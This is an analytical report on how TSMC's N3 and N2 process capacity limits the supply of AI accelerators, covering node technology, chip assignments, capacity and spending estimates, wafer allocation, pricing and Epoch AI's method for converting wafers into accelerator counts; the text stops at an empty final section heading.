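# TSMC's N3 and N2 processes as a limit on the supply of AI accelerators

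## The N3 and N2 processes and the AI chips made on them

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. TSMC says it manufactured 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Those customers include nearly every company with a leading AI accelerator (a chip for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU). N3 and N2 are the two most advanced generations of manufacturing technology, or process nodes, that TSMC runs in volume. The industry calls them "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre", but these numbers are labels and do not give the length of any part of the chip.

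For about a decade, phone chips used the newest node first and AI accelerators followed roughly one node later. In 2026, most of the main accelerator families moved to N3 at nearly the same time, and the first are now moving to N2. TSMC's capacity on these two nodes therefore directly affects how much computing power AI developers can buy.

### From a design to an accelerator

A company such as Nvidia sends the finished layout of a chip to TSMC, which then takes months to make the chip. TSMC first prepares a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. It then builds many copies of the chip side by side on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. TSMC makes the transistors first, then adds layers of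 metal wiring on top. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that use it.

Test equipment then checks every copy, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies. Some dies have defects and do not work. The yield is the share of dies that work.

A large accelerator needs more silicon area than one die can have, because a standard lithography machine exposes at most about 26 by 33 mm at a time. Designers therefore split the accelerator across several dies. TSMC joins these to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supplied by the memory makers, in a packaging process called CoWoS. The dies and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring. People usually mean the finished package when they say "a GPU" or "a TPU".

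A new node shrinks the transistors and wires, so the same circuit takes up less of the wafer. It also makes each transistor more efficient. TSMC quotes this gain as either more speed at the same power or less power at the same speed, and a designer can choose between them but can't get both in full. In a data centre, electricity and cooling limit how much an operator can install, so the power saving often matters more than the extra speed.

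### The N3 family

TSMC began volume production on N3, its 3-nanometre process, in late 2022. In the third quarter of 2023, N3 brought in 6% of the company's wafer revenue, while the previous generation, N5, brought in 37% (TSMC, 2023).

The first version of N3, N3B, had a poor start. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes this to yield problems and to a cost that the gain in density did not justify. Most customers waited for N3E, a relaxed version with far fewer EUV layers. Each EUV layer requires another pass through one of the most expensive machines in the factory, so using fewer layers makes the wafer cheaper. N3P, an enhanced version of N3E, entered its second year of volume production in 2025. It matters most here because Nvidia and Amazon both chose it for their 2026 accelerators.

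TSMC has since added two more variants. N3X, for high-performance computing, started volume production in 2025. N3C is a cheaper and simpler process that builds on N3P and lets customers reuse existing circuit blocks with little redesign. TSMC expected volume production of N3C in 2026.

In its early years, N3 was a process for phone and personal computer chips. Apple used it for its A17 to A19 iPhone processors and the M3 to M5 chips in its Macs. Qualcomm and MediaTek made phone processors on it, and Intel bought N3 wafers for two generations of laptop and desktop chips.

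TSMC's revenue reflects the change since then. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 33% a year later, according to the Chinese transcript of the October 2026 earnings call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). TSMC's total revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion between those two quarters. If wafers made up about the same part of the total in both, N3 revenue roughly doubled, and N5 revenue grew slightly even though its share fell from 37% to 28%. Customers are therefore still buying N5 wafers, even as new designs have moved to newer processes. Revenue depends on price as well as volume, so these figures can't be used to count wafers.

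### N2 and the nanosheet transistor

N2 changes the shape of the transistor. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate controls whether current can flow through a silicon channel. The shorter the channel, the harder it is for the gate to shut the current off completely, and the current that leaks through wastes power. Up to and including N3, TSMC has used the FinFET, whose channel is an upright fin. The gate covers three sides of the fin but not the fourth, where the fin joins the silicon below. N2 uses the nanosheet, or gate-all-around, transistor, in which the channel consists of several thin horizontal sheets, one above another, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* lists the benefits as better control of the channel, less leakage and room to make the transistor smaller without losing speed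 or efficiency.

TSMC also put new capacitors into the wiring that supplies the transistors with power. Capacitors there store a small amount of charge nearby, which steadies the voltage when a block of circuits suddenly switches on. The new ones hold more than twice as much charge per unit area as the previous design.

TSMC started volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025. It says N2 chips will run 10–15% faster than N3E chips at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. Density is 15% higher than N3E's for a chip that is half logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuitry, and up to 20% higher for logic alone.

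With 15% more transistors per area, a circuit that filled 100 square millimetres on N3E fills about 87 on N2, so moving to N2 fits only a little more circuitry on each wafer. The power gain is larger. A die of the same size and speed, with 15% more transistors, would still draw about 14–20% less power than its N3E predecessor. These are TSMC's own figures, and *TSMC and the Race for 2nm Capacity* (Nenni, 2026) adds that the real gain depends on the design. The gain is also smaller for a chip that moves from N3P rather than N3E, because N3P already improves on N3E.

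New nodes usually lower TSMC's profitability at first, and N2 has done the same. Gross margin fell 1.3 percentage points to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips. N2 made up 8% of wafer revenue that quarter. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the October call that yield was good and production was ramping up at both N2 sites, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

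Two follow-ups to N2 matter for AI. N2P refines N2, adding another 5–10% of speed or cutting power by a similar amount, and TSMC scheduled its volume production for the second half of 2026. A16 is a larger change that builds on N2P and moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, an arrangement TSMC calls Super Power Rail. In an ordinary chip, power and signal wires compete for space in the layers above the transistors, so the move frees the front for signals. In figures that Tom's Hardware compiled from TSMC's announcements, A16 offers 8–10% more speed than N2P, or 15–20% less power, and 7–10% more density. If TSMC's power savings at each step from N3E to A16 are compounded, a circuit on A16 would need a little over half the power of the same circuit on N3E at the same speed.

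Backside power requires extra design work and mainly benefits large chips that draw a lot of current. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on the roadmap that TSMC presented in Munich in November, describes AI as the only field with current demand for A16. According to the report, mass production will start around the end of 2026 and the first chips will follow about a year later. This explains why Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* lists A16 as a 2027 launch, although TSMC had long promised production in 2026. Most other customers will probably stay on N2P, then move to a last refinement called N2U in 2028 before adopting the next full node, A14.

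### Which accelerators use which process

TSMC publishes its revenue by node but does not break it down by customers' chips. The process assignments in the table come from Chiam and colleagues (March 2026), except for Nvidia's Feynman, where the only evidence is supply-chain reporting. Where the latest information on a chip is a plan, the table gives the date of that plan.

| Accelerator | TSMC process | Status |
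|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4NP (N5 family) | Shipping |
| AMD MI350X | N3 family | Shipping |
| Google TPU v7 | N3E | Shipping |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3P | Shipping; main ramp in the second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3P | Shipping; volume ramp under way in August 2026 |
| Google TPU v8 | N3 family | Planned (March 2026), with first volumes during 2026 |
| Meta MTIA, new generation | N3 family | Planned (March 2026), in low volume |
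| AMD MI400 series | N2 for compute dies, N3 for the others | Planned (March 2026) |
| Nvidia Feynman | A16, according to reports | Planned for the second half of 2028 |

Microsoft belongs on the N3 list too: it announced its Maia 200 accelerator, a 3-nanometre TSMC part, in January 2026.

Unlike the other accelerators, AMD's MI400 uses both nodes, with its compute dies on N2 and its supporting dies on N3. Google is keeping its eighth-generation TPU on N3, so its TPUs will move to N2 in the ninth generation at the earliest.

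There is less evidence on Feynman than the number of reports suggests. IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026) relays an August article in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, in which industry sources expect Nvidia to use A16 and to stack dies. 快科技's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026) came out the same day with nearly the same details, so the two are best treated as one piece of evidence. Reports also name Nvidia as the first customer for A16, but the first A16 chips should appear around the end of 2027, and the reports put Feynman in the second half of 2028. Either another customer will use A16 first, or one of the two schedules will shift.

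Nvidia may also use the N2 family for its planned Rosa CPU, which is not an accelerator. TechNews' *台積電 2 奈米再添 AI 大客戶* (2026) reports a market rumor that the chip will use N2 or A16. Other reports say Nvidia is competing with Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek for N2 supply, which customers have supposedly booked in full for 2026. Nenni calls the claim that N2 is fully booked "completely nonsense" to anyone who knows how wafer agreements work.

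### The other N3 chips in an AI system

AI systems need N3 wafers for CPUs and network switches as well as accelerators. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks together with its Vera CPU, the host processor that feeds data to the accelerators and runs the ordinary software around them. According to Chiam and colleagues, all the silicon in Vera uses N3P. The NVLink 6 switch, which connects the GPUs inside a rack, is also made on N3, as are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Nvidia's Spectrum 6, which connect racks to each other.

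Optical links also use some N3 capacity. Data travels between racks as light through glass fibre, and a signal-processing chip at each end corrects distortion in the signal. Rubin gives each GPU 1.6 terabits per second of external network bandwidth, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to start the adoption of 3-nanometre versions of these chips, which handle 200 gigabits per second per lane.

An operator that wants more Rubin GPUs therefore needs more N3 silicon than the GPUs contain. It also cannot easily substitute one kind of chip for another, because a rack is useless without its switches or host processors. TSMC's Wei said in October that CPUs for agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and networking chips were adding to the demand from accelerators, as 张 records.

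### Why the accelerators arrived together

Phones used to come first on new processes for both commercial and technical reasons. *Apple-TSMC*, another SemiAnalysis study (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), estimates that Apple took more than half of the output at the launch of every major TSMC node from the 20-nanometre generation of 2014 up to N3, and in some cases nearly all of it. TSMC knew Apple's orders about three years ahead and could plan factories around them. In effect, Apple paid for the time TSMC's engineers needed to learn how to get a good yield from a new process.

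Die size gave Nvidia a technical reason to wait before moving to a new node. Defects are most common when a node is new, and a single defect can ruin a die. A phone processor is small, so most copies on the wafer have no defects. An accelerator die close to the size limit of the lithography machine is much more likely to have one. Kundojjala and colleagues describe Nvidia as buying wafers one or two nodes behind the leading edge, on customised versions of N5 and N4. Nvidia used that family for two successive generations, Hopper and Blackwell.

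By 2026, N3 was the next step for nearly every AI chip designer. N3P was in its third year of volume production, the problems with N3B were well in the past, and N2 was still new, with Apple as its largest customer. A designer who kept to the usual practice of staying one node behind the newest would choose N3 without coordinating with rivals. This explanation is partly inference, because Chiam and colleagues document the convergence in more detail than they explain it, but it fits the order in which the chips came out.

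The first AI accelerators on N3 arrived over a period of more than a year. AMD, which tends to adopt new nodes early, was already using N3 for the MI350X, and Google had TPU v7 in production during 2025. Wafer production for Amazon's Trainium3 began in early 2026, and Rubin's ramp came later that year. The large increase in volume came in 2026, when Google greatly increased TPU shipments and production of Rubin and Trainium3 began. Many current phone and PC processors were still on N3 when the accelerators moved to it.

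The lag between phone chips and AI chips is getting shorter on the nodes after N3. TSMC normally starts a new node with small mobile chips, but it planned to ramp up N2 with phone processors and large AI designs at the same time. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple's share of N2, including the A16 node, to be 48%, which would be the first time in a decade that Apple's share of a new node fell below half. They expect phones to skip A16 altogether.

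They do not think this will last. A14 is designed for both phone chips and large chips, and they forecast that Apple will take 67% of it. They made that forecast in January 2026, when they put high-performance computing at 58% of TSMC's revenue for 2025. Its share had reached 68% by the third quarter of 2026, with smartphones down to 21%. TSMC's high-performance computing category also includes PC processors, including Apple's Mac chips, but such a large shift within a year makes a return to Apple's old position look less likely than it did in January.

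## Why wafer supply fell behind demand

TSMC does not publish how many N3 or N2 wafers it can make. The available figures come from analysts and from Taiwanese newspapers, which mostly cite unnamed people in the supply chain. For many of these figures, the source does not specify whether it counted wafers entering the factory or leaving it.

On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), an analyst recalled a chart from the company's spring symposium. The chart showed N2 capacity growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and combined N3 and N5 capacity growing about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. C.C. Wei answered only that the numbers were now bigger.

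### How many wafers TSMC can make

TechNode put N3 capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, still less than customers had ordered. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cited a newspaper report that TSMC could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of expectations. Global Semi Research puts capacity at a little above 150,000 at the end of 2025 and 180,000–200,000 at the end of 2026, so it probably grew by between a fifth and a third during the year. The 200,000 figure assumes that all eight phases of TSMC's main N3 site in Tainan run at a standard 25,000 wafers a month each.

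That is more than some people expected. Wccftech's earlier *tsmc 3nm production capacity to almost reach limit by 2026* put N3 capacity at only 140,000–145,000 by the end of 2026, while Nvidia was asking for 160,000.

Estimates for N2 vary more. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* gives about 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, and TrendForce's August report gives just under 100,000. The highest figure, 140,000, comes from the newspaper Liberty Times, cited in TrendForce's *Earnings Call Preview* (2026). Five months earlier, the same newspaper's estimate was 60,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025). Because the newspaper more than doubled its estimate in five months, its figure is weak support for the top of the range, and about 100,000 looks like the better guess.

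### What a new production line needs

A production line needs a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the wafers. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the limit on N3, because without more of it TSMC has nowhere to put more machines. In March 2026 they expected N3 to stay in short supply for two years.

Wei said in January that a new fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build. Money spent in 2026 would therefore add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with the large increase coming in 2028 and 2029. Ben Thompson quoted these remarks that month in his Stratechery essay *TSMC Risk*.

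TSMC's accounts of tool supply varied during 2026. In June, Wei said that advanced chipmaking equipment was in short supply and that its makers blamed a lack of components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said he expected no bottleneck to TSMC's expansion because the company prepares with toolmakers well in advance. In October, TSMC again described tool supply as tight. These statements are compatible if TSMC has secured machines for the fabs it has announced but would struggle to get many more at short notice.

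Engineers then have to qualify the line by running test wafers and adjusting the process until its yield and the chips' behaviour match those of existing fabs. Customers also check the results. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, the building was finished and crews were installing tools in October 2026, but TSMC did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Accelerators from that fab will reach data centres even later, because each wafer spends months in production.

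### Getting more from existing fabs

Until the new buildings open, TSMC has to get any additional N3 wafers from the fabs it already runs. It can convert N5 lines in Taiwan, since many of the machines work on both processes. But Nvidia makes Blackwell on the N5 family, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026, so converting a line too early would replace output of one AI chip with output of another.

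TSMC also moves some steps of the N3 process to other fabs. Wccftech reports that idle lines for the older N6 and N7 processes would take over "back-end" work and free enough room for another 5,000–10,000 N3 wafers a month. "Back-end" here probably means the upper wiring layers, which are coarse enough for older machines to make. The gain would be roughly 3–6% of N3 capacity in mid-2026.

The third method is to run production lines above their rated capacity. That capacity is based on an expected speed for each machine and an expected amount of maintenance downtime, and engineers can improve on both. For this reason, Chiam and colleagues expected N3 utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. Such gains are quick, but they get harder to repeat as less room for improvement remains.

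### What TSMC is building

According to 张's transcript of the October call, Wei said that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. It is making an exception for N3. In July it planned three new N3 fabs, and by October it had added a fourth to the plan, the second of the two in Tainan.

| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
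| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC has not disclosed the size of these fabs. If the first two each opened with one standard phase of 25,000 wafers a month, they would add about 28% to a base of 180,000. Most of that increase would come after 2027 because a new line takes time to reach full output. For N2, Wei expected annual capacity to more than double in 2027, above the 70% growth rate on the symposium chart.

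In January, TSMC planned capital spending of $52–56 billion for 2026. It raised the range to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October. It assigns 70–80% of the money to advanced processes. Wei attributed the increase first to demand and second to higher tool prices, so part of it buys no additional capacity.

In July TSMC also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, counting packaging plants. The wafer fabs among them are for N2 and later processes, so they will not directly relieve the N3 shortage, and they have no public schedule. In all, TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction in October. It plans 13 in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six more abroad.

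### The dispute over TSMC's caution

Chiam and colleagues write that the AI boom caught TSMC "flat-footed". The rush to build AI data centres began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Thompson makes the same criticism, pointing out that TSMC's spending fell in both 2023 and 2024 while the large cloud companies were raising theirs. Because a fab takes two to three years to build, he traces the present shortage to those two years, and he calls TSMC the brake on the AI build-out.

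Thompson does not think TSMC acted irrationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, and they remain if the orders don't come. An idle fab loses value every year, and spare capacity lowers the prices other fabs can charge. He objects that TSMC's customers bear the risk of underbuilding. If TSMC builds too little, they lose the revenue they would have earned from the missing chips, and that loss never appears in TSMC's accounts.

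TSMC's defence is that demand is hard to forecast. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the size of the budget and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. TSMC therefore asks its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies, about their plans. It also sends staff to check on the progress and power supply of American data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage. Wei said in July that he discounts customers' forecasts, even though he thinks each one is honest, because "all the truth together is not a truth". Several chip designers can each expect in good faith to win the same order from a cloud company, and a foundry that built for all of them would build too much.

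That is a fair reason to discount forecasts, but a weaker explanation for cutting investment in 2023 and 2024. TSMC had some excuse for not foreseeing the surge in demand for N3 in particular, because AI accelerators were still made on the N5 family in 2023. But it could have built cleanrooms without predicting the node, and delayed buying the tools, which make up most of a fab's cost, until it knew which process customers wanted.

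TSMC's capital spending still follows its revenue fairly closely. techsoda (2026), in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, puts it at around 30% of revenue over the past three years. TSMC's results and fourth-quarter guidance imply 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, so the midpoint of its capital budget is about 35% of revenue. That share is higher, but it hardly suggests that TSMC is investing ahead of its sales. On the October call, management expected revenue to grow faster than capital spending if TSMC does its job right, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). Thompson's prediction that the shortage will outlast the current round of building therefore looks reasonable, though analysts expect another large increase in capital spending. The forecasts 张 cites for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion.

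TSMC has not said how large the shortfall is. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for N3 and newer processes exceeded supply by 30–50% and asked whether the true figure was higher, Wei declined to give a number and called the shortfall "a very big gap".

### Who gets the wafers

TSMC plans capacity with its customers years ahead, and when there is too little, it decides how much each customer gets rather than auctioning its wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, it gave AI chips clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. AI customers buy larger dies and more packaging, so TSMC earns more from each product. They also account for most of its growth, and AI developers back their orders with multiyear commitments.

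TSMC's largest customers still have the best access to its capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports, citing supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging in September. But allocations do shift. Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit, gained N3 capacity after Amazon sent more AI designs to TSMC. Wei said in July that TSMC works with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators.

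Phones are the main source of wafers that TSMC could reassign. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' N3 orders for 2026 at 437,000 wafers. They expected these orders to shrink because rising memory prices were making phones more expensive and would reduce sales. They estimated that moving a quarter of those wafers to AI would yield about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if enough memory and packaging were available.

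The N2 ramp can raise accelerator output well before many accelerators use N2, because each phone design that moves to N2 frees wafers on N3, the process most accelerators use. Apple has reportedly secured more than half of the initial N2 capacity, according to Wccftech's *tsmc 2nm monthly production to reach 140000 units in just one year*, which leaves less for the first AI chips on N2.

### Why higher prices have not ended the shortage

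TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. In August 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that an N2 wafer could cost up to $30,000, or 50% more than an N3 wafer, which implies about $20,000 for N3. Large customers negotiate their own terms, so a range of roughly $17,000–22,000 for N3 is safer to use than a single price.

Reports of TSMC's pricing plans conflict. Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time before* that Wei told shareholders on 4 June 2026 he would keep prices stable. On 12 June, TechNode cited industry insiders who said TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year.

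TSMC's gross margin does not show whether it raised N3 prices. N3 brings in about a third of wafer revenue, so a 15% price rise across the whole node would lift the gross margin by about 1.6 percentage points. TSMC expected the N2 ramp to lower the margin by 3–4 points over the same months, which would hide the gain. Wei may also have meant only that TSMC would not exploit the shortage. He said in July that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, and joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin.

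Whether an N3 wafer costs $17,000 or $22,000 makes little difference for an AI accelerator. Chiam and colleagues' estimate for reassigned phone wafers works out at about 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPU v7s per wafer. Each Rubin therefore uses about $2,700–3,400 of N3 silicon, and each TPU about $1,200–1,600.

The Rubin figure is probably too high for the GPU alone. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size, and each Rubin GPU uses two for computing, so a defect-free wafer would supply about 30 GPUs at a wafer cost of roughly $700 each. The estimate's lower count of GPUs per wafer may allow for defective dies and for the other N3 chips in a rack. Even at the estimate's higher cost, a 15% price rise would add at most about $500 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so few buyers would cancel an order because of it.

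Wafer prices would have to rise to several times today's level to balance supply and demand. AI companies could pay much more for their wafers, but many phone makers could not, so higher prices would mainly move N3 wafers from phones to accelerators. TSMC already does some of this through allocation. Higher prices would also shift profit from Nvidia and the cloud companies to TSMC, but they would not add cleanroom space any sooner.

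Wei says TSMC limits its price increases because it is a partner whose customers have to succeed. This also benefits TSMC in the long term, because steep increases would give those customers a strong reason to pay for a rival's development.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC's technology, and neither can make a chip designed for N3 without changes to the design. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits, so engineers must rework the chip, try it on test wafers and raise the yield. Wei said in July that changing foundries takes about five years, including the time to prepare capacity. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Thompson, who wants them to switch, agrees that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years.

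Samsung has made the most progress with AI customers. It has won Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla is also developing with TSMC, and Chiam and colleagues report that it has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Chips already designed for Samsung can add supply soonest. An accelerator that a customer began adapting to Samsung's process in late 2026 would probably not reach large volumes before 2028 or 2029, when TSMC's new fabs are also due to add significant supply.

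Intel has the support of the US government, and customers can earn political goodwill by using it. But Borecraft puts the likely maximum for Intel's most advanced line, 18A, at about 40,000 wafers a month, less than a quarter of TSMC's N3 capacity, and Intel needs some of those wafers for its own processors. The timetable for an outside customer's new accelerator would be much the same as at Samsung.

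A credible rival to TSMC could increase supply even before it shipped many chips. Thompson argues that TSMC will take on more risk only if it fears losing customers, and that the extra fabs it then built would add to the rival's. Wei said in July that TSMC considers competition whenever it plans capacity, and in October that it did not want to leave business to others. But he attributed the higher spending to demand and dismissed Samsung's hopes of catching up as "a pipe dream".

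Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan in Texas, is the furthest from production. *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion. Intel joined the project in April. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing using some of the capacity, provided that TSMC runs the fab. A week earlier, Musk had said that his own companies would build and run it and that TSMC could sublease part of it, according to *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026). TSMC is separately assessing Texas for a site of its own but has not chosen one.

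SpaceX and Tesla have yet to negotiate Terafab's timelines and spending commitments. Wei estimates that a fab building takes two to three years, so even a fab run by TSMC with a proven process would be unlikely to deliver many wafers before 2029. If Musk's companies run Terafab themselves, they will also have to learn to make advanced chips, and Musk wants to modify the standard tools.

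## How wafer counts are turned into chip counts

The only figure TSMC publishes in wafers is a total for all its processes. TSMC (2026) told shareholders in June that it shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 300 mm wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024. Analysts have to use revenue, die sizes and yields to estimate how many of those were N3 wafers, or how many accelerators they held.

The AI Chip Components dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, covers the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. For each quarter, it estimates what share of the world's advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM each company used. The logic share is the number of wafers the company's accelerators needed, divided by the number that foundries shipped. Forecasters use the same arithmetic in reverse to work out how many accelerators an expected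 number of wafers could supply.

### From revenue to wafers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides TSMC's wafer revenue from each node by an assumed average price per wafer. The assumed price is $20,000 for N3, with a range of $17,000–22,000, and $17,500 for N5. N3 brought in $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, which gives 400,000 wafers, or about 133,000 a month. Samsung and Intel also make some advanced wafers, so Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity and raises the count to 445,000.

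SemiAnalysis counts 385,000 TSMC wafers for the same quarter, 4% fewer than Epoch AI. In the three quarters before that, Epoch AI's counts were 6–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. For the whole year, SemiAnalysis's total is 1.19 million and Epoch AI's is 1.28 million. Dividing TSMC's N3 revenue by SemiAnalysis's total gives an average price of about $21,600 per wafer, so a price 8% above Epoch AI's assumption would remove the difference. Epoch AI also suspects that its fixed price is a source of the difference, because the real average changes with the mix of N3 variants and customers.

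### N3 output in 2026

The dataset ends with 2025. The 2026 figures in the table below are a new calculation that applies Epoch AI's $20,000 price to TSMC's later results.

The calculation has to leave out TSMC's revenue from packaging, masks and other work. In the notes to its second-quarter accounts, TSMC (2026) reports wafer revenue of NT$1,073.7 billion out of a total of NT$1,270.4 billion, or 84.5%. The share was 85.4% in the first quarter and 85.1% in the first half of 2025. TSMC also reports N3 revenue directly in the notes, at NT$320.6 billion, about a quarter of the total. Total revenue was $40.20 billion, according to TSMC's (2026) earnings release, so N3 brought in about $10.1 billion.

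If wafers again made up 85% of TSMC's $46.7 billion total revenue in the third quarter, N3's 33% share of wafer revenue was $13.1 billion.

| Quarter | N3 revenue | Wafers at $20,000 each | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (Epoch AI) | $8.0 billion | 400,000 | 133,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $7.8 billion | 389,000 | 130,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $10.1 billion | 507,000 | 169,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $13.1 billion | 655,000 | 218,000 |

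The second-quarter result agrees with the 160,000–175,000 wafers a month that TechNode reported as N3 capacity. The third-quarter result is too high, since according to press forecasts TSMC would not reach 180,000 wafers a month until early in the fourth quarter. Wafers also take months to make, so many of those TSMC shipped in the third quarter must have entered the fab in the second, when capacity was lower.

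A higher average price could explain most of the excess. Revenue of $13.1 billion would match 180,000 wafers a month if each wafer sold for about $24,000, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range. But SemiAnalysis's counts already imply a price of $21,600 for 2025. A 15% increase, the largest that TechNode's sources expected for the second half of 2026, would bring that to about $24,800 and the implied output to 176,000 wafers a month. The third-quarter revenue is therefore weak evidence that N3 prices rose. A shift towards more expensive N3 variants, or towards customers with smaller discounts, would also raise the average price.

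An error in the wafer share could explain much less. The share would have to fall from about 85% to 70% in a single quarter to bring output down to 180,000 a month. A fall to 80% would only reduce output to about 206,000.

Timing may also have played a part. TSMC records revenue when it ships wafers, so wafers finished in one quarter and shipped in the next count toward the later quarter. A price of $20,000 a wafer gives an average of 172,000 wafers a month over the first nine months of 2026. That is only a little high for a period when reported monthly capacity rose from just over 150,000 to nearly 180,000. TSMC can also run its lines somewhat above their rated capacity.

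### From accelerators to wafers

For the demand side, Epoch AI starts from its own estimates of how many accelerators each company sold, most of which it derives from revenue and average selling prices. It then converts them into wafers:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Accelerators per wafer" is the number of accelerators that a wafer without defects would supply. The calculation includes packaging yield as well as die yield because, when a package fails, TSMC usually has to discard good dies along with the memory it has joined them to.

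Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator reaches its buyer ten weeks after TSMC completes the wafer. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the accelerators sold in a quarter to wafers from the previous quarter and 3/13 to wafers from the same quarter. It measures the delay from the wafer's completion because wafers in the supply figures, which come from revenue, are also counted when they ship.

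Sales figures also exclude chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of it to data-centre GPUs, in line with their share of revenue, and divides that amount by the estimated cost of making each chip. An unfinished GPU may have used logic wafer capacity but no memory or packaging, depending on its stage of production. The central assumption is that 70% of unfinished GPUs have reached packaging.

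After the United States restricted sales of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of unsold stock. At the estimated production cost, this comes to 600,000–700,000 GPUs, which matches independent reports. Epoch AI counts the wafers used to make them even though they brought in no revenue.

Epoch AI uses a different method for Google and Amazon because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. For Google, it starts with a forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for one fiscal quarter from Broadcom, which helps to design and supply the TPU. Epoch AI subtracts 40% for networking chips and attributes 85% of the rest to TPUs. It estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

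### The simulation

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and a most likely value. A computer picks a random value for every input and calculates the result, repeating this 10,000 times according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The median result is the published estimate, and the middle 90% of the results form the interval around it.

The simulation draws each input independently. If it draws too high a yield for one chip, it will often draw too low a yield for another, and the errors partly cancel. Real errors may instead all go in the same direction, for example if the public information on yields is too optimistic for every chip. The true uncertainty is then wider than the simulation's interval.

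Annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones, because an error in the lag or in the date of an inventory build-up often only moves wafers from one quarter to the next. Most of the outside estimates that Epoch AI compares with its own are also annual, and the two sets agree fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan's figure is 52,000. For demand, these comparisons cover only packaging and memory, so they support the estimates of how many accelerators each company made but do not test the die yields used to convert those accelerators into logic wafers.

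### What the four companies used in 2025

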